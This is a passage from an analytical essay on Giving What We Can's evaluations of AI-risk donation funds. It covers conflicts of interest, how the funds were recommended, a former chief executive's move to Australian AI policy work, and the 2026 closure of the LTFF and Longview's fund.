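The team gave the ECF credit for making grants that donors could understand and for spreading its money over several risks. GWWC had wanted a fund like that from the start, so the ECF was bound to score well, and this further consequence is harder to correct for. Townsend repeated the warning about the conflict here and noted that both features could make the grants less cost-effective.

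GWWC, Longview and EA Funds were also projects of one legal entity, Effective Ventures, so GWWC shared a parent with three of the four candidates it approved. Andrew Gimber, another commenter, asked what would happen if the team decided that one of its sister organisations was allocating money badly. Hoeijmakers replied that the projects were managed separately, that nobody pressed GWWC to recommend EA Funds, and that GWWC did not recommend two of EA Funds' other funds. The last point is weak, because the team had not looked at those two yet. GWWC's published criticisms of the LTFF and the Animal Welfare Fund are better evidence of independence.

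### What "recommended" meant

The team compared evaluators only with others in the same cause. Giving What We Can says it tried to keep good options available in three causes "rather than taking a view on how impact varies" between them.

At first the team looked for evaluators that reliably found the most cost-effective opportunities according to some plausible worldview. Outside reviewers objected that no evaluator could claim to meet that standard if it was taken literally. The team explained that it meant something weaker, roughly that it had not evaluated any other option that was clearly better.

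GWWC had few catastrophic-risk funds to compare. Large funders such as Open Philanthropy did not take donations from the public, and the team knew of Founders Pledge's fund but had not examined it. GWWC therefore recommended the LTFF and the ECF because it knew of nothing clearly better for an ordinary donor who had already chosen this cause. It was not claiming that money does more good when spent on AI risk than on malaria nets.

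Grilo tested this approach in an online Q&A with the research team in November 2023, asking what GWWC would tell someone with $1 million and no preferred cause who wanted to defer to it completely. Townsend said it would probably suggest dividing the money equally among the three cause funds. That would put about $333,000 into catastrophic risk, or about $167,000 each for the LTFF and the ECF. Townsend added that this was not the ideal way to handle moral uncertainty, since people with different worldviews could do better by trading with each other.

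Townsend defended the approach as close to Open Philanthropy's worldview diversification. GWWC looks for the best option by the standards of each worldview it considers plausible enough. Townsend also anticipated an objection about who decides which worldviews qualify. The research team made that decision, drawing on other organisations' work, and Townsend conceded that "we don't have a strong justification here".

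Grilo also suspected habit played a part. From 2020 to 2022, GWWC's pledgers gave about nine times as much to improve human wellbeing as to improve animal welfare, and an organisation with that history might hesitate to tell donors that animals should come first. Townsend agreed this was a danger. The team had not compared human and animal charities, but Townsend said difficult conclusions about causes were "very much within the scope of our work" if the team could justify them.

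This defence works well for donors who already know their worldview and want the best option within it, but less well for Grilo's millionaire, who asked for help choosing between worldviews. Under an equal split, the share for catastrophic risk depends on how many causes GWWC lists. The team was interested in adding climate change as a fourth cause, which would have cut that share from a third to a quarter without any new evidence about AI.

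### Did the method favour what is easy to measure?

A commenter called James raised this worry about animal welfare. GWWC had recommended The Humane League's campaigns for better treatment of chickens but none of ACE's ten other recommended charities. James thought the team had put too much weight on being sure of some good result and too little on the largest expected result.

In the reply on the Giving What We Can post, the team accepted part of this. It had seen extra material on only three of ACE's charities. It chose The Humane League largely because of two published studies of such campaigns and a referral from Open Philanthropy, so the other charities had little chance of being chosen. But the team denied looking for certainty. It said it wanted the highest expected impact, and The Humane League was the only one of the charities for which it could make that case.

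James's criticism is fair about The Humane League but weaker when applied to the catastrophic-risk funds. If GWWC had simply preferred whatever is easiest to measure, those funds should have done worst. The funds passed because the team mainly judged how they made decisions and compared them only with each other. Even in that comparison, the LTFF's thinner records did not reduce its half share.

### Did the AI-risk funds have an easier test?

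In *Our 2024 evaluations of evaluators*, Giving What We Can declined to recommend Founders Pledge's Global Health and Development Fund. The fund aimed to make grants at least ten times as cost-effective as GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to people in poverty. Giving What We Can's team found errors and poorly supported guesses in some of the calculations, so the true figure could have been below ten. The senior researcher who managed the fund had also just left. The team thought the fund might still be as good as GiveWell's recommendations, but could not justify saying so.

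A commenter on the EA Forum compared this with the two catastrophic-risk reports. In those reports, the team admitted to conflicts of interest, limited access and little expertise, but still recommended both funds, partly because it knew of nothing clearly better. GWWC usually presented its recommendations for all three causes together, and the commenter had come away thinking that the LTFF was at least comparable to GiveWell. The commenter suggested adding a small label to riskier options.

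Townsend, who had left GWWC by then, replied that its goal was to help donors do the most good according to their own worldview, which does not always mean pointing them to the most thoroughly checked option. Someone very worried about AI would probably still want to give to the LTFF or the ECF, even if they thought GiveWell's evaluations were better. Townsend saw no easy solution, and feared that warning labels would make the funds look worse than they were.

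Townsend is right about the decision itself. The Founders Pledge fund had to match GiveWell, which donors could already use. Donors had no such alternative to the LTFF and the ECF, so rejecting them would have left donors worried about AI with no recommendation. In another reply, GWWC argued that its evaluations push evaluators in every cause to improve, because a fund that falls behind can lose its recommendation. That pressure was weak here because the team did not re-examine either catastrophic-risk fund in 2024.

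The commenter was right about how Giving What We Can (GWWC) presented the funds. Its page for the Risks and Resilience Fund suggested the fund to donors who want to "be confident your money will go to highly effective funding opportunities". In the report behind it, Townsend called Longview's grants only "plausibly highly cost-effective". GWWC's methods page warns that its confidence varies from cause to cause, but its example is animal welfare rather than AI risk.

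## Freeman's move to AI policy and the closure of both funds, 2024 to 2026

Freeman announced on 10 September 2024 that he would leave GWWC on 3 October. GWWC's board named Sjir Hoeijmakers as interim chief executive (Giving What We Can, 2024). Freeman's reasons were mostly personal. He had recently lost people close to him and become a father, and he felt worn down after a hard 18 months. GWWC had also just finished separating from Effective Ventures. He thought he had to either commit to another three to five years or let someone else take over.

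### Causes in the resignation letter

In his letter to the community, "So long, and thanks for all the shrimp", Freeman wrote that the job had let him contribute to "a variety of causes I care about" by raising money for all of them. The charities he thanked by name included the Against Malaria Foundation, which funds malaria nets; The Humane League, which campaigns for hen welfare; and the Centre for the Governance of AI.

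He also thanked people who had changed his mind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, had challenged him "to fear an AI apocalypse". Cameron Meyer Shorb, who works on animal welfare, had helped him learn to love shrimp. So Freeman was already worried about AI while he ran GWWC, but he didn't say in the letter that it mattered more than the other causes.

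He planned to reassess which causes to focus on and what kind of job would suit him. One possibility was "something more object-level", meaning working directly on a problem instead of raising money for others to do so. Another was to stay in philanthropy and go deeper on a single topic.

### AI policy work in Australia

By March 2025 Freeman was posting on the EA Forum for Good Ancestors, an Australian policy charity. Good Ancestors had spent several months coordinating a campaign for that year's federal election, under the name Australians for AI Safety. In an open letter, the campaign asked the next government for an AI safety institute and an AI Act with mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI. It also published a scorecard of candidates' positions and helped voters email candidates who had not stated a position.

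Australia had promised an institute when it signed the Seoul Declaration, an international statement on AI safety. The campaign said Australia was the only signatory that had not yet delivered. Forecasts gave about a 40% chance that no party would win a majority, which would have let small parties and independents bargain over such promises. The organisers kept their demands fairly narrow so that an Australian government might accept them. Toby Ord, GWWC's co-founder, was among the campaign's signatories.

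The government announced the institute on 25 November 2025. In *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, the ministers responsible, Ayres and Charlton, said it would evaluate new AI capabilities and support a timely response to risks. The UTS Human Technology Institute (2025), a research centre in Sydney, pointed out that this confirmed Australia's 2024 commitment to join an international network of such institutes. In a press release carried by EIN Presswire (2025), the campaign's organisers said their community had called for an institute since 2023. The commitment and much of the lobbying came before the election campaign, though the campaign may have helped.

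Freeman then began recruiting. On 17 December he posted a job notice and invitations to two online information sessions. Good Ancestors' *Join the Founding Team* (2025) encouraged Australian citizens with relevant skills to apply, mostly by 18 January. It argued that early hires could make an unusually large difference because Australia has far fewer people trained for this work than the US or UK, so a good applicant is harder to replace. GWWC's evaluators reason similarly about money when they ask what would happen without a donation.

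The institute was running by mid-2026. Charlton said in *AI Safety Forum*, a speech from that year, that it had begun testing frontier models in its first month. Paul Salmon, a professor who had signed the campaign's letter, was about to join as a research lead.

The campaign had less success with the AI Act. Charlton said the government would regulate AI through existing laws and agencies, with new powers where needed, and that the institute would not be a regulator. The government went further in November 2026, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese proposed AI safety mandates. The AIMN's *Monash experts* (2026) reported academics' comments on whether the mandates would go far enough to prevent harmful incidents.

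In June 2026, Freeman's EA Forum profile listed no current employer. His latest forum post was from December 2025, so he had not written there in 2026 about how AI compares with other causes.

### Choosing a job and advising donors

Freeman's move does not mean that he thinks donors should put AI first. A donor can split $1,000 between causes, and GWWC can raise money for three at once, but a person can usually work full-time on only one. The choice of job also depends on a person's skills, where they live and who is hiring. Freeman's marketing background and Australian contacts made him an obvious fit for an Australian campaign, but they give donors no reason to prefer AI safety to malaria nets.

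In his posts about the campaign and the institute, Freeman asked for signatures, emails to candidates and job applications. He did not ask GWWC's donors to move their money. In 2026 his profile still described him as a 10% pledger who gives to effective charities.

The move is still some evidence that he considers AI work very valuable, as he presumably does, since he took it up after saying he would reassess his causes. But someone who believes that AI policy mostly needs people and malaria charities mostly need money could sensibly work on AI and donate to malaria charities.

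### The 2025 evaluations

Giving What We Can (GWWC) still relied on the 2023 reviews for its recommendations on AI risk. *GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators* covered only GiveWell and the Happier Lives Institute, which looks for charities that do the most for people's wellbeing. GWWC continued to rely on GiveWell but chose not to rely on the Happier Lives Institute yet, a decision it called unusually difficult.

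One reason was that the team redid the Happier Lives Institute's 2022 assessment of the Against Malaria Foundation, using assumptions from the institute's own later work, and found malaria nets roughly level with the charities the institute recommended. The estimate was very uncertain.

GWWC listed the LTFF and Longview's ECF among its next priorities for re-evaluation. It wanted to review all the evaluators in a cause at the same time, but it was short of staff and found the timing hard to coordinate.

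A lot of money depended on the old reviews. Giving What We Can's grant records show that in 2025 the Risks and Resilience Fund sent each of the two funds about $449,000 from its dollar donations, plus smaller amounts in pounds and euros. Both funds announced they were closing before GWWC could review them again.

### Why the LTFF closed

The LTFF's managers announced in August 2026 that they were stepping back. One of them explained why in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), adding that the others might not agree with every point.

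When the LTFF started in 2017, few other funders made grants for AI safety. By 2026 there were many, and some were working out how to give away billions of dollars from employees of AI companies. The manager thought the field was short mainly of people who notice important ideas others have overlooked, and less so of people to assess applications. The manager believed people develop this judgement by doing research or building organisations, which full-time grantmaking leaves little time for. So the LTFF had relied on part-time grantmakers. But its parent, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), worked much better with full-time grantmakers, who could get through many small applications.

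The managers also had other work they thought would do more good. One of them, Oliver Habryka, had just started Lightcone Commons, a platform where several funders choose grants together.

Legal risk was another problem. Some of the grants that most excited the manager went to individuals, companies or projects close to politics, and these took a lot of CEA's time and exposed it to the most risk, so the manager had begun to avoid considering some grants. The manager wrote that CEA's caution was reasonable, but did not want to keep making that trade-off.

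The LTFF had about $3.7 million left. Its managers kept control of roughly $2.8 million to spend on existing applicants and other longtermist projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons. On that platform, evaluators rank projects and each funder chooses which evaluators to follow. If several funders want the same project, they share the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. A commenter warned that in such a small field, many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people awarding the money.

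The remaining $0.9 million or so went to start the Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds launched as the LTFF closed. EA Funds gave the new fund a different name because the LTFF's record mostly reflected its managers' judgement, and the new team had not earned that reputation.

### The Transformative AI Fund

The new Transformative AI Fund has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, and a narrower scope than the LTFF. The LTFF could support any work to protect the long-term future, though in practice it had come to fund mostly AI safety. The new fund pays for biosecurity or nuclear work only where it overlaps with AI. Its grants are usually below $150,000 and go mainly to new projects in technical AI safety and AI governance. A small share may go to work on questions such as whether AI systems can have experiences that matter morally.

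The new fund promises quick answers and quarterly reports that explain some of its grants. GWWC had found the LTFF weakest in these two areas. The first report is due before the end of 2026, but the fund has not yet set a target for response times.

The fund argues that small donors should give to AI safety now, even if billions of dollars are on the way. Large funders need established organisations to support, and those organisations first need someone to pay for a small pilot, often with as little as $25,000. This is a good argument if large funders ignore grants of that size. It is weaker if platforms like Lightcone Commons, which planned to give out $15 million to $25 million in its first round, take over the funding of these pilots.

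### Why Longview closed its fund

Longview Philanthropy said in its closure notice, *Emerging Challenges Fund* (2026), that running a public fund across several causes takes sustained attention, and that it is best at advising major donors. The fund had received money from more than 2,000 donors since August 2022 and had granted over $3.5 million.

Longview is still funding work on AI. In *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, an appeal from around the end of 2025, Longview Philanthropy said it would go into 2026 with six AI grantmakers and offered people giving over $100,000 access to private funds, including one for frontier AI. Only donors receive the reports on these funds, which lets Longview support riskier or confidential projects. Wealthy donors still had access to Longview's AI specialists after the closure of its fund designed to make grants that small donors could understand.

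Neither Longview nor the LTFF's managers said that AI risk had become less important or that there was nothing good left to fund.

### GWWC's response

Giving What We Can (GWWC) wanted to complete several new evaluations in 2026. It approached eight evaluators, but only Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund was available and ready, according to *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026). GWWC began evaluating that fund and aimed to have results by December.

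That field does seem to have room for more money. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* describes a consortium that received promising proposals worth over $68 million in its first round and could award $5.4 million. But even if the nuclear fund passes, GWWC will still have no recommended fund for donors who are mainly worried about AI.

More evaluations will follow in early 2027. EA Funds has agreed to a review of the Transformative AI Fund, which should have made enough grants by then to be judged. GWWC accepts that it might not find a fund it can rely on. In that case, its research team would consult experts and choose grants itself, which it has rarely done.

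GWWC said that donations to the Risks and Resilience Fund received before October 2026 would still go to the two closing funds, because both could spend the money well in a final round. If someone gave $1,000 in August, each closing fund would get $500 under the usual even split. If the LTFF divides its half the way it is dividing the rest of its balance, about $125 would go to the Transformative AI Fund, which GWWC does not yet recommend.

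If the nuclear fund passes its evaluation, it will probably get part of a $1,000 donation made in November, on the normal quarterly schedule. GWWC has not said how much, but does not expect to give the fund everything. If the share were 40%, for example, the fund would get $400 and GWWC would hold the other $600 until the 2027 results. If the fund fails, GWWC will hold the whole $1,000 until then. GWWC expects to return to regular quarterly grants from the second quarter of 2027.

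Waiting a few months is sensible for a donor who wants GWWC to check a fund first, but harder to accept for someone who thinks the next year or two will decide how AI turns out. GWWC suggests that donors who want their money spent sooner look at the funds it lists but has not evaluated. People who choose its All Causes Bundle, which divides a gift among GWWC's three cause funds, may not realise that part of their money could be held back.

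### What GWWC recommends now

Giving What We Can's *Donation platform* shows that GWWC had ten recommendations in April 2026 and nine in August. By 5 December, its *Best Charities* listed six programs in global health, two in animal welfare and none in catastrophic risk. GWWC had not added the nuclear fund.

GWWC therefore does not currently recommend a separate AI fund. But it lists some as "supported", meaning they work on an important problem in a reasonably promising way and can receive donations through its platform.

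| Fund | GWWC's position in December 2026 | Work on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI Fund | Supported; evaluation likely in early 2027 | Its whole focus |
| Founders Pledge's Global Catastrophic Risks Fund | Supported; not evaluated | Some, alongside other risks |
| Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund | Supported; evaluation begun in 2026 | Mainly nuclear policy |
| Risks and Resilience Fund | GWWC's own fund, still open | Depends on the new evaluations |

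The Founders Pledge fund has supported US-China talks on AI. According to its *Founders Pledge* page, Giving What We Can used to recommend the fund because Founders Pledge ran it, but stopped after deciding to rely only on evaluators it had examined.

Giving What We Can's page for the Transformative AI Fund, *Effective Altruism Funds*, counts it as a good sign that the LTFF's managers gave the new fund about $1 million they could have distributed to grantees themselves. This is fairly weak evidence, because the managers wanted to wind down the LTFF without funding worse projects, and the gift helped them do that.

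The same page now describes AI risk with more urgency than GWWC did in 2021, when GWWC's timescale was this century. According to the page, AI "may soon match or exceed people on most cognitive work" and could cause global harm through accidents, misuse or a rapid concentration of power. GWWC's *April news*, a 2025 newsletter, used milder wording, calling AI safety and governance "a cause area worth considering" and noting that direct work and lobbying matter too.

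GWWC also still gives donors reasons to choose other causes. Its *Reducing global catastrophic risks* calls reducing these risks the least tractable of its high-priority causes, meaning the hardest to make progress on. In August 2026 that page still named the ECF as GWWC's recommended fund.
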